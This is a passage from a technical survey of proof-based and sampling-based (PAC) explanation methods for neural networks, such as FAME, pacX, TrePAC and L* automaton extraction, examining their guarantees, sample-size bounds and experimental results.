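The largest speedup is on GTSRB-CNN, where FAME takes 7.4 seconds and VeriX+ takes 185, a factor of 25. FAME's explanations are also slightly shorter, which is possible because those from VeriX+ are minimal (no feature can be removed) but not necessarily the smallest that exist. However, the 7.4-second explanations are not proven to be minimal. The version of FAME that includes this check takes 138 seconds, which is only about 1.3 times faster than VeriX+.

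On GTSRB-FC, FAME gives larger explanations than VeriX+, with 333 features against 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations are consistently smaller. They explain that when FAME finds no batch to free, it falls back on a search like VeriX+'s but with looser bounds. In the same results, a single round of batch freeing on this network leaves 243 features, which is odd because further rounds should only lower that number.

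Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers and connections that skip some of them. The exact methods ran out of time or memory. With a radius of 2/255, one round of batch freeing freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. They report an average of 241 freed pixels for the full method and don't explain the discrepancy. Depending on which figure is right, the explanations keep about half or three quarters of the image.

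### Fixing neurons to their phase

A proof can also be restricted by neuron activity instead of by a radius. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (September 2026) do this in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Each ReLU neuron is either active, with a positive sum, or inactive. Their method runs the original input through the network, records the phase of each neuron, and limits the proof to inputs that put some or all of the neurons in the same phase. With every phase fixed, the network is a linear function, and the solver no longer has to consider two cases per neuron.

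A proof about this restricted network doesn't automatically hold for the original one, in which a different input could switch a neuron. The method therefore adds the phase conditions to the explanation:

final explanation = (explanation of the restricted network) and (every fixed neuron keeps its phase)

Both networks give the same answer on any input that satisfies the phase conditions, so a proof for one also holds for the other on these inputs. The combined explanation applies to fewer inputs but is correct for all of them.

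For example, the three-input network from the discussion of interpolants has two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(2x1 + x3) and ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3). It returns class 1 when the first output is at least four times the second. On the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 3, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The network always returns class 1 when the neurons are in these phases, so the explanation needs only the phase conditions, "2x1 + x3 is above 0, and x2 is at most x1 + x3". This explanation covers about 83% of the cube of possible inputs, compared with 50% for the earlier interpolant, "x1 + x3 is at least 4".

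Sufficient feature sets can't express conditions like these, so the method uses Craig interpolation. It also has two less restrictive versions. One fixes no neurons and only has the solver try each neuron's original phase first. The other, a hybrid, finds a nearby input that the network classifies differently. It does not fix the neurons whose phase differs between the two inputs, because they are likely to matter for the boundary between the classes.

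Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer and up to 14 layers for images or 8 for medical data. The time limit was 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. Interpolation without fixing or guidance never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing every neuron was fastest on traffic signs and medical data, but it timed out on some of the deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks because the large number of constraints slowed the solver's linear arithmetic. The hybrid version avoided this problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

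VeriX was much slower than Kolárik and colleagues' method on images, and slightly faster only on the heart attack risk task. They could not get VeriX+ to run on their deeper networks, so these results don't show how their method compares with VeriX+ or FAME.

With a conservative interpolation algorithm, fixing neurons made the explanations wider on heart-attack networks with up to four layers, although one might expect the reverse. Every explanation from the version that only guides the solver lay inside the corresponding explanation with all neurons fixed. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler constraints make it easier for interpolation to generalise. With less conservative algorithms, the explanations often overlapped without either containing the other.

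The main drawback is that the explanations are too long for anyone to read as rules. Fixing all the neurons in a 14-layer network adds 700 conditions, and each can involve all 3,072 input values of a colour image, which makes about two million coefficients. The explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. Other software can still use such a formula, for instance to find how far each pixel can darken without changing the class.

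### The distance to language models

The largest network in these experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier, has 4.2 million weights. DistilBERT, the small language model that Geng and colleagues explained without proofs, has about 16 times as many parameters, and current language models have many billions.

Proof-based explanation faces obstacles besides network size. Exact solvers need a piecewise-linear network, such as a ReLU network, but Transformers use softmax, which is not piecewise linear, in every layer. Linear bounds can handle softmax, but they get looser with depth, and on ResNet-2B they were already too loose to free more than a few pixels in one round. A radius also suits pixel brightness better than word choice. A language model picks each piece of text from tens of thousands of options, so a certificate like FAME's would need a budget for every option.

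## How does a sampling-based PAC explanation work?

Proof-based methods need a network's weights, but pacX, by Neider and Ghosh, uses only the network's outputs. They justify this on the grounds that exact symbolic reasoning doesn't scale to the large networks in real use, and that the person who wants an explanation may not have access to the weights. The tradeoff is that pacX gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

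### The region and the error

A user of pacX first chooses a class c and a region of inputs to explain, which Neider and Ghosh call a query. The region can be a box, such as all loan applicants aged 30 to 40, or a ball around a single input. A region that contains every input gives a global explanation, but Neider and Ghosh expect most networks to be too complex to explain globally.

The explanation is a logical formula that joins conditions such as "age < 0.25" with "and", "or" and "not". It is perfect if, for every input in the region, the formula is true exactly when the network's answer is c. This is a stronger requirement than the one for an abductive explanation, because the formula must also be false wherever the network gives another answer.

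pacX doesn't look for a perfect formula. For a network f, a formula h, a region Q and a distribution D, h is an ε-explanation if

Pr( x is in Q, and h is wrong about whether f(x) = c ) < ε, for x drawn from D

### Proposing and testing formulas

pacX alternates between two programs, a synthesizer and a verifier. The synthesizer proposes a formula, and the verifier tests it on random inputs. If the formula is wrong on any of them, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input together with the correct truth value. The synthesizer must then find a formula that fits this counterexample and all earlier ones. When a formula passes every test in a round, pacX returns it and stops.

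The synthesizer uses syntax-guided synthesis, a technique for generating programs automatically. The user writes a grammar specifying the allowed formulas, and a solver searches for one that obeys the grammar and fits the examples. Neider and Ghosh used the solver CVC4 with a grammar for formulas in DNF. The formula must fit every counterexample, whereas ordinary machine learning tolerates some errors on its training examples.

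The example neuron, with weights 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 5, shows how this can go. Suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the synthesizer always proposes the shortest formula that fits, taking features in order when there is a tie. The first five rounds might be:

| Round | Tests | Proposed formula | Inputs it gets wrong (of 16) | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
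| 1 | 74 | never fires | 8 | 1, 1, 0, 1 fires |
| 2 | 88 | always fires | 8 | 0, 1, 0, 0 doesn't fire |
| 3 | 102 | x1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 fires |
| 4 | 116 | x4 | 6 | 1, 1, 0, 0 fires |
| 5 | 130 | x1 or x3 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 doesn't fire |

A new formula can be worse than the previous one. "x4" fits all three counterexamples found by then, but it is wrong three times as often as "x1", which the verifier had just rejected. A user who stopped the loop after round four and kept the latest formula would get the worse of the two.

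With these settings, only an exact formula is good enough, because a single wrong input is already an error of 1/16, or 6.25%. Every counterexample is an input the synthesizer hasn't seen before, so after at most 16 of them it must propose an exact formula.

### Why passing the tests is enough

The number of tests grows from round to round. In round i, the verifier draws

n = (1/ε)(i · ln 2 − ln δ), rounded up

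fresh inputs from D. Suppose the formula in that round is bad, meaning that its error is at least ε. It then passes each test with probability at most 1 − ε, so its chance of passing all n tests is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn) ≤ e^(−i · ln 2 + ln δ) = δ/2ⁱ

The chance that a bad formula passes in any round is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which stays below δ however many rounds there are. The inputs must be fresh because the synthesizer fitted its formula to the old counterexamples, so the formula will pass on those.

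For ε = δ = 0.05, this gives the 74 tests in round one, 88 in round two and 130 in round five. If "x1" were tested in round one, it would pass all 74 tests with probability (14/16)⁷⁴, or about 0.00005.

Trepan allowed the same 5% risk at every leaf, so its total risk grew with the size of the tree. pacX avoids this by halving the allowed risk each round, and each round needs only about 14 more tests than the one before. The formula for n doesn't include the number of features or weights, so for the same ε and δ, 74 tests in round one are enough for either a neuron with four inputs or a language model.

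The proof shows that pacX returns a bad formula in at most 5% of runs, but not that 95% of the formulas it returns are good. If the grammar contains no good formula, most runs return nothing, and every formula that pacX does return is bad.

The test is also stricter than the 5% tolerance, because a single counterexample rejects a formula. A formula with an error of 1% has only a 48% chance of passing the 74 tests of round one and a 27% chance of passing the 130 of round five. In practice, the synthesizer has to find a formula considerably more accurate than the user requested.

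### When the loop must end

Neider and Ghosh prove that pacX always stops under either of two conditions. The first is that the grammar allows only finitely many different formulas. Each counterexample rules out the formula that produced it, so pacX never proposes the same formula twice. It therefore eventually finds a formula that passes or runs out of candidates.

If pacX runs out of formulas, Neider and Ghosh have it report that no explanation exists within the grammar. This is too strong, since the search has only shown that no formula in the grammar is perfect. Suppose the grammar allows only single features and ε is 0.15. The formula "x1" has an error of 12.5%, so it is a valid ε-explanation of the example neuron. But round one now has 25 tests, and "x1" has less than a 4% chance of passing them all. pacX would most likely reject it, try the other features and then report that no explanation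 exists.

The other condition is that a perfect explanation exists and the synthesizer always returns the first formula that fits, in a fixed order such as from shortest to longest. As counterexamples accumulate, the returned formula can only move later in the order, and it never moves past the perfect formula because no counterexample rules that one out. If only finitely many formulas come before the perfect one, pacX reaches it unless an earlier formula passes the test.

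Neither condition helps much with a trained network. If the network's class boundary is slanted, no explanation built from thresholds on single features can match it perfectly. It is easy to make a grammar finite, and Neider and Ghosh did so by allowing only a fixed set of thresholds for each feature. But even seven yes/no conditions can be combined into 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, formulas with different meanings, so knowing that the search will end gives little idea of how long it will take.

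### What pacX achieved in experiments

Neider and Ghosh first tried pacX on a black box whose logic they knew, a small decision tree for the Zoo dataset, which describes animals by 16 features. The tree classifies an animal as a fish if it has fins and doesn't breathe. As a global explanation, pacX returned exactly that rule in 0.42 seconds, including 0.32 seconds for the synthesizer. The verifier tested about 130 inputs on average. When Neider and Ghosh restricted the region to animals that don't breathe, pacX shortened the rule to "fins".

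They then explained neural networks trained on three datasets: Adult (census records), Iris (flower measurements) and Zoo. Each explanation concerned a region around one input, with ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of 300 seconds. The results are averages over 300 runs:

| Dataset | Conditions in the formula | Accuracy | Synthesizer's share of the time | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.2 | 0.69 | 96% | 173 |
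| Iris | 7.3 | 0.85 | 98% | 105 |
| Zoo | 6.5 | 0.89 | 99% | 220 |

The formulas are short enough to read. One formula for the Adult dataset is true if a person is young and well educated, or has less education, low capital gains and working hours below a high threshold. But pacX reached the time limit on all three datasets, so none of these results has the guarantee the method was designed to give.

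Neider and Ghosh attribute the low accuracy to the time-outs. They don't define accuracy for these experiments, but it probably means agreement with the network. If so, even the Zoo formulas disagree with the network on about 11% of inputs, more than twice the tolerance, and more tests would only have confirmed that they weren't accurate enough.

Sampling took 1% to 4% of the running time, and the synthesizer took the rest. The synthesizer's work depends on the grammar and the counterexamples, not on the number of weights in the network. pacX therefore avoids the dependence on network size that limits proof-based methods, but it has to solve a different hard search problem.

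Loosening the grammar didn't solve this. When formulas no longer had to be in DNF, the synthesizer was much faster, but its formulas were far larger. They were also less accurate on Adult and Iris, and about equally accurate on Zoo. Neider and Ghosh explain that these formulas were too specific to the counterexamples to generalise. The verifier kept rejecting them, so it took up most of the time instead.

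The regions may also have made the task harder, because they were less local than they sound. Neider and Ghosh scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and included all inputs within a cosine distance of 0.5. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two inputs, so halving every value of an input produces another input at distance zero from it. Iris has four features, and if a flower's four scaled values are equal, the region around it contains every other possible flower.

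### Recurrent networks that pacX's sister method could certify

The same loop has produced certified explanations of neural networks, but only small ones trained on simple patterns. *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) presents LEXR, which explains recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time, and in this paper they either accept or reject it. LEXR uses the same numbers of tests as pacX, but its formulas are in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "at some point", "always" and "next". Its synthesizer looks for the smallest formula that fits the counterexamples.

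One network had learned to accept any word over the letters a, b and c that contains an a. When Ghosh and Neider asked about words that contain a b, LEXR returned the explanation "a at some point, and b at some point". This took 13.5 seconds on average, including 2.4 for the verifier, and used about 1,400 random words.

Another network was supposed to accept only words in which b immediately follows every a. It made no mistakes on its test set, but LEXR's verifier found a word that broke the rule and the network still accepted. The formula that LEXR certified was therefore longer than the intended rule. An auditor would want to know about this kind of error.

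On a network that checks whether parentheses balance, LEXR produced fully accurate formulas for nine of the 12 regions that Ghosh and Neider tried. For the other three it always hit the 400-second limit, and the formulas it had by then were 54% accurate on average. The loop works well when a short formula describes what the network has learned, but otherwise it tends to run out of time, as it did on Adult, Iris and Zoo.

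### What can be said when time runs out

A formula from an unfinished run can still have a bound on its error, though a looser one. Ghosh and Neider give such a bound, based on the number of counterexamples in the last set of tests, but they found that it often exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. Even in a favourable case, where a formula is wrong on 13 of 130 tests (10%), the bound on its true error is more than a third.

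A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, does better. If we test one finished formula on n fresh inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For the same 13 errors in 130 tests, this gives a bound of about 21%.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses this inequality in its acceptance test. The method accepts a candidate if the measured disagreement stays below a threshold, so a single counterexample no longer rules it out. With a threshold of 10%, a margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, the test needs 600 inputs and allows up to 60 disagreements. A candidate that passes has a true error of at most 15%, with 95% confidence.

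This takes more tests than round one of pacX, but a network can label 600 inputs in far less than the 300 seconds that pacX spent on each explanation. If the accuracy of 0.69 on Adult measures agreement with the network, a similar test could have certified an error of about 36% for a typical formula. The guarantee would be valid, but a formula with that much error would explain the network poorly.

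### Small regions can hide large errors

pacX's definition has a gap that matters most for local explanations. An input counts as an error only if it lies in the chosen region, but the error is a share of all inputs drawn from D. If the region has probability q, the error rate inside it is

Pr( h is wrong | x is in Q ) = Pr( x is in Q and h is wrong ) / q < ε/q

With ε = 0.05 and a region that contains 10% of inputs, the formula could be wrong on up to half of the inputs it is supposed to explain. If the region contains less than 5% of inputs, every formula meets the error bound, including one that is wrong on every input in the region.

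The example neuron shows this problem in the region where x1 is off and x2 and x3 are on. The region contains only two of the 16 inputs, and the neuron fires on one of them, where x4 is also on. The formula "never fires" for this region is wrong on that input, so its error over all 16 inputs is 1/16. That is within a tolerance of 0.1, but the formula is wrong on half the inputs in the region.

The verifier is likely to miss this because few of its tests land in a small region. If the region contains one input in a thousand, there is a 93% chance that none of the 74 tests in round one falls inside it, in which case the first formula passes.

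Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, work out how large this effect can be for explanations that use at most k yes/no features. Their distribution favours inputs close to the one being explained, x. Each feature on which an input differs from x multiplies the input's probability by e^(−σ), so a larger σ keeps the sample closer to x. They prove that the error among the inputs an explanation selects can exceed its overall error by a factor of up to

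(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ

This is the same division by q. Each feature matches x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so all k features match with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ. When σ is 0, all inputs are equally likely and the factor is 2ᵏ, or 128 for seven features. An overall error of 5% then guarantees nothing about the inputs that match x on those features. When σ is 3, the factor for seven features is about 1.4.

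The gap is easy to close by drawing the tests from inside the region. pacX's theorem holds for any distribution, so it also holds for D restricted to the region, and ε then limits the error rate there. For a box, one can often draw such inputs directly. Alternatively, one can keep D and lower the tolerance to qε, where q is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in the region. If the region contains one input in a thousand and ε = 0.05, the first round would then need 73,778 tests, about 74 of them inside the region. Either way, the guarantee depends on D resembling the inputs that the network receives in use.

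### Has later work overcome the time-out?

Later methods synthesize explanations faster or for larger inputs, but they give up part of pacX's guarantee. *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, drops the verifier. It takes a fixed set of inputs with the network's outputs and uses cvc5, the successor to CVC4, to find a short program that reproduces every output. For a network that predicts diabetes from eight features, synthesis took less than a second in most cases.

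They also explained a network with about 34,000 parameters that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Fitting a program to 100 images took 19 seconds on average, and the time rose steeply with the number of images. The programs compared the brightness of 13 pixels on average, while an ordinary decision tree for the same images used 51. Programs fitted to 40 images agreed with the network on about 90% of other images.

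Bjørner and colleagues point out that a program is not guaranteed to be right about any image outside the set it was fitted to. A final test on fresh images could give a bound, but these programs would almost certainly fail pacX's own test. A program with an error of 10% has a chance of about 0.0004 of passing 74 tests.

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) keeps a PAC guarantee but changes what it covers. The method draws one sample at the start and uses a solver to find the best decision diagrams of up to seven nodes. A diagram counts as one of the best if no other is more accurate without being more complex, or simpler without being less accurate. The user can then choose from the whole range of trade-offs.

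With ε = δ = 0.05, 333 to 365 samples were enough. One black box was a loan-approval network with five hidden layers of 200 neurons. Finding a diagram for it typically took nine seconds, though the slowest search took more than six minutes. The diagrams were built from only three to six predefined conditions, depending on the task.

The guarantee is that a diagram is nearly as accurate as the best one of its kind, which may still match the network poorly. The sample sizes also depend on the assumption that some allowed diagram matches the black box perfectly. This can't be true in the aircraft example, where the most accurate diagram matched only 94% of the samples. Without the assumption, the formula would require about 15,000 samples for the loan network instead of 365, and the solver's problem grows in proportion to the sample.

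Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, tested how far this method scales. They restricted it to decision trees with fewer than six tests and gave it 20 minutes per task. Of their four main tasks, it finished the two with three and four features but returned no tree for the two with six and eight. The networks had only 28 hidden neurons, so the difficulty came from the number of possible trees, not the size of the network.

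The paper's method, ALPO, spends half its time on a randomised search that always keeps the best trees found so far. It then uses a solver to check whether any slightly better tree exists. On the two tasks where the older method found nothing, ALPO returned at least four trees for each and confirmed two of them as locally optimal, meaning no tree within a small margin beats them.

Part of this progress comes from weaker requirements, such as accepting a locally optimal tree, which may be much worse than the best one. Joshi and colleagues also set ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, so a tree that agrees with the network on 80% of the sample might agree on only 55% of all inputs, and even that bound has a 10% chance of being wrong. None of these methods certifies a short formula at pacX's original tolerance for the kind of network on which pacX ran out of time.

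## Can extracted trees, Horn rules and automata carry a PAC guarantee?

pacX spends nearly all its time looking for a formula and hardly any testing it. Fitting a decision tree is much quicker, and some kinds of rules and automata have learning algorithms with a proven limit on the number of questions they need. Several researchers have therefore kept the random tests and replaced the formula search.

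### TrePAC: computing the sample before growing the tree

Trepan decided leaf by leaf whether it had seen enough inputs, which gave no guarantee for the finished tree. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, designed TrePAC to give one for the tree as a whole:

1. Choose ε and δ, the largest number of tests n that the tree may contain, and the number k of mistakes it may make on its sample.
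2. Compute the sample size m from these values and the number of possible trees.
3. Draw m random inputs and have the network label them.
4. Grow the tree from the root, each time choosing the test that leaves the least uncertainty about the network's answer.
5. Stop when the tree makes at most k mistakes, when it has n tests, or when no leaf needs splitting.

A tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves, so TrePAC stops splitting a leaf once it contains at most k/(n + 1) mistakes. If every leaf meets this limit, the tree makes at most k mistakes in total. If the tree reaches n tests and still makes more than k mistakes, the sample size gives no guarantee for it.

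### Why the number of possible trees matters

TrePAC uses the same inputs to choose the tree and to judge it, whereas pacX judges each formula on fresh inputs. A tree that disagrees with the network on 20% of inputs has about an 11% chance of matching it on ten random inputs. Among 1,000 such trees, about 107 would match on all ten, and a learner looking for a perfect match could return any of them. TrePAC therefore needs a sample large enough that probably no bad tree matches the network on every input in it.

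The calculation is short when k = 0. Let |H| be the number of possible trees. As with pacX, a tree with an error above ε passes m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that any bad tree does so is at most

|H| · (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ |H| · e^(−εm)

This is at most δ if m is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε. Adding up the chances this way is called a union bound. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of trees requires only three or four more inputs when ε = 0.2.

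For a tree that may make k mistakes, the theorem of Ozaki and colleagues requires m to be at least k/ε and

m ≥ (1/ε) · ( ln( |H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ ) + k ) + k

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree in H that makes at most k mistakes on the sample has a true error of at most ε.

The theorem also assumes that some tree in H matches the network perfectly, which is unlikely for a real network. The union bound holds without this assumption, because it limits the chance that a bad tree looks good whatever function the network computes. The network's simplicity matters only for finding a good tree. If no small tree comes close to the network, TrePAC will use up its n tests, make more than k mistakes and have no tree to certify.

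The version of the formula that Ozaki and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 leaves out the number of ways k mistakes can be spread over a sample. The revised version includes it, which raises the sample for three tests and five mistakes from 187 inputs to 204. But when k = 0, the revised formula can give too small a sample. For three tests it gives 124 inputs, fewer than the 132 from the standard bound above. At ε = 0.2, 124 inputs are still enough, because using (1 − ε)ᵐ directly shows that only 119 are needed. At ε = 0.01, however, the formula would give about 2,190 inputs, while the union bound requires about 2,630.

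### "She" or "he": a test on BERT and RoBERTa

Ozaki and colleagues tested TrePAC on two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a blank in a sentence. The sentence was "[blank] was born [period] in [place] and is a [occupation]", and the tree predicted whether the model would fill the blank with "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 22 yes/no features. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a certified tree agrees with the model on at least 80% of sentences, with 90% confidence.

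The sample sizes ranged from 124 to 546 and depend on the number of possible trees, which Ozaki and colleagues put at n²². The usual count is the number of tree shapes multiplied by 22 choices for each test and two classes for each leaf. For three tests, this is 5 × 22³ × 2⁴, or 851,840 trees.

| Tests (n) | Sample, k = 0 | Sample, k = 15 | Trees by n²² | Trees by the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
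| 3 | 124 | 349 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁵ |
| 6 | 201 | 425 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 257 | 481 | 1.0 × 10²² | 9.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 18 | 321 | 546 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10³⁸ |

n²² overestimates the number of trees with up to ten tests, so those samples are larger than necessary. It greatly underestimates the number with 18 tests, for which the union bound with k = 0 requires 409 inputs instead of 321. The true requirement may be lower because many of the counted trees give identical answers, but n²² doesn't correct for that. The underestimate matters because the trees matched all the models' answers in the sample only when they had 18 tests.

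Trees with ten tests stayed within the limit of five mistakes, and smaller trees met the limits of ten and 15. The error rate on the sample stayed below 20% in every setting, which Ozaki and colleagues describe as consistent with their theorem. An error rate below 20% does not by itself certify a tree. With 124 inputs and k = 0, a tree could make 24 mistakes and still be below 20%, but the theorem would not cover it.

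The trees depended mostly on occupation. Of the most frequent rules that Ozaki and colleagues extracted from them, half were "nurse → female" and another 46% were "industrialist → male", "footballer → male" or "boxer → male".

The PAC guarantee is unnecessary here because the template yields only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences. Running the model on all of them would give the exact fidelity of any tree, with no ε or δ. The largest sample has 546 random draws but would contain only about 281 different sentences if all sentences are equally likely, so it takes more queries and gives a weaker result. Labelling the samples took about 85 to 510 seconds, so labelling all 360 sentences would probably have taken a few minutes.

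Ozaki and colleagues chose this case to test whether the method was practical, whether it agreed with an earlier study of the same models, and whether trees made the results easier to read, and it serves those purposes well. The sample size would hardly change for a template too large to enumerate. With 100 yes/no features and ten tests, about 330 inputs would be enough at the same ε and δ. Testing only the finished tree on fresh inputs would take far fewer, because the bound would need to cover only one tree.

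### Learning an automaton by asking questions

For networks that read sequences, the standard approach is Angluin's 1987 algorithm L*. It learns an unknown automaton from membership queries, which Trepan also used, and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, L* proposes an automaton and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a word on which it is wrong.

Suppose a network reads words made of the letters a and b, and accepts those in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. L* records the answers in a table with a word in each row and an ending to add to it in each column. At first, the only ending is the empty one. The network accepts the empty word and rejects both "a" and "aa". Since "a" and "aa" look the same, L* proposes an automaton with two states, which accepts only words without an a. The counterexample "aaa" proves this wrong, so L* adds the ending "a":

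| Word | Nothing added | "a" added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |

All three rows are now different. The next automaton has three states and is correct.

If some finite automaton matches the network and every answer is right, L* finds the smallest such automaton in a polynomial number of steps. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm. According to *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018), Angluin showed in 1990 that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these automata from membership queries alone or equivalence queries alone. For example, if a network accepts only one password of 20 letters, each a or b, a learner using only membership queries may have to try about a million words to find it.

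### Answering an equivalence query about a network

Classifying a word with the network answers a membership query. L* also needs a test of whether an automaton matches the network on every word, and the network can't provide this, so it must come from another source.

A solver can answer an equivalence query exactly. *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning* (Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2019) does this for binarized networks, learning a decision diagram instead of an automaton. A SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula can be true, searches a chosen region for an input on which the network and the diagram disagree. If there is none, the diagram matches the network exactly on that region. But each equivalence query then requires a proof about the network, with the same limits on network size as other proofs.

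In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use the internal state of a recurrent network, which is the list of numbers it updates after each symbol. They divide the possible states into a few regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rough automaton. Then they compare this automaton with the one from L*. When the two classify a word differently, they run the network on it to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the word is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions and compare again.

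Every counterexample this method finds is real. But as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, the two automata can match while both differ from the network, so the method does not guarantee equivalence.

Random sampling needs no access to the network's internals. Angluin proposed accepting an automaton if it agrees with the target on enough random words, and Mayr and Yovine adapted this to neural networks in 2018. If each query uses as many tests as in pacX, the total chance of accepting an automaton with an error above ε stays below δ.

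L* may never finish if no finite automaton matches the network. Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the words, according to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020). If L* stops because it reached one of these limits, the automaton it returns has not passed the random test and does not have the PAC guarantee.

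A random test is a batch of membership queries, so it is still unlikely to include the password. An automaton that rejects every word would almost certainly pass. The guarantee would be correct, because the automaton is wrong about just one in a million words of that length, even though that word is the only one that matters for a password checker.

### Sampled and searched counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on networks that check whether parentheses balance in words over an alphabet of 26 letters and two parentheses. They gave each method 400 seconds. With each counterexample, L* learned to handle one more level of nesting.

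| Network type | Agreement, searched | Agreement, sampled | Nesting depth, searched | Nesting depth, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

GRU and LSTM are two common designs for recurrent networks. Agreement is measured against the network's answers on its training set. On the GRU network, the search found ten counterexamples, the slowest in about 11 seconds. Random sampling found two, and the second took 33 seconds. The network had made no mistakes on its training set of about 44,600 words, but it accepted a word with unbalanced parentheses that the search found.

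Sampling does badly because deep nesting is rare in random words. A random word of six symbols is "((()))" about once in 480 million tries. A PAC guarantee over such words would be easy to obtain but would mean little. Suppose the network has learned the task perfectly, and an automaton accepts exactly the words without parentheses. On random words of ten symbols, the automaton is wrong only about 3% of the time, so it meets a tolerance of 5% even though it rejects every word with balanced parentheses.

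Another network recognised simple email addresses and was 100% accurate on 40,000 training and 2,000 test words. The search quickly found that the network accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. The search still didn't produce a usable explanation, because L* had reached 134 states when time ran out and that automaton did little better than guessing on the training set. Counterexamples can therefore reveal a network's mistakes even when no small automaton describes the network.

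When the user has a requirement in mind, such as "every opening tag must have a closing tag after it", Khmelnitsky and colleagues check each automaton that L* proposes against that requirement. If the automaton accepts a forbidden word, they run the network on that word. If the network accepts it too, the network violates the requirement. If the network rejects it, the word is a counterexample for L*. They use random sampling only when the automaton meets the requirement.

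This found mistakes faster than either pure random testing or extracting a complete automaton and checking it afterwards. A loop in the automaton can also lead from one mistake to many more, because repeating part of the word often gives another word that the network gets wrong. If the method finds no mistake, the conclusion is again based on random words.

### Horn rules from language models

A Horn rule has any number of conditions and at most one conclusion, as in "if a and b, then c" or "a and b never occur together". Computers can reason with sets of such rules in polynomial time. Angluin, Frazier and Pitt showed in 1992 that a learner can also find such a set in polynomial time with membership and equivalence queries.

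Horn rules can't express every function. If two inputs satisfy a set of Horn rules, so does the input that has only the features they share. The example neuron breaks this condition because it fires on 1, 1, 0, 0 and on 1, 0, 1, 0, but not on 1, 0, 0, 0. Any Horn rule that excludes the last input also excludes one of the other two, so on a function like this the 1992 algorithm may add and delete the same rules forever.

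*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) changes the algorithm so that it always stops. The goal is to find the Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that every accepted input satisfies. When an input consists of exactly the features that several accepted inputs share, the new version sets it aside with a special rule that excludes only that input. The algorithm can take exponential time if it has to set aside many inputs.

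How much an envelope explains varies widely. The envelope of the inputs on which the example neuron fires contains no rules. The envelope of the inputs on which it doesn't fire is exact and has four rules: x1 and x2 are never both true, x1 and x3 are never both true, x1 and x4 are never both true, and x2, x3 and x4 are never all true.

In the earlier study that Ozaki and colleagues used for comparison, Blum and colleagues applied the method to the same four BERT and RoBERTa models, with a similar sentence and ten occupations. A membership query checks whether the model's pronoun matches a given gender, and random descriptions replace each equivalence query. For a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, one model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%.

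They stopped each run after 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries and repeated each setting ten times. With 200 queries, five rules appeared in every run for all four models. In the models' answers, nurses were never male, and priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers were never female. A run took between one and just over two hours with 50 queries, and between 12 and 16 hours with 200.

These rules have no PAC guarantee because of the limit on queries. A run that reaches the limit ends with rules that have not passed a random test. Running the algorithm without the limit could have given a PAC guarantee, as Ozaki and colleagues point out, but it might have taken much longer. Finding the same rule in ten runs is good evidence that the method is stable, but it doesn't bound how often the rule is wrong.

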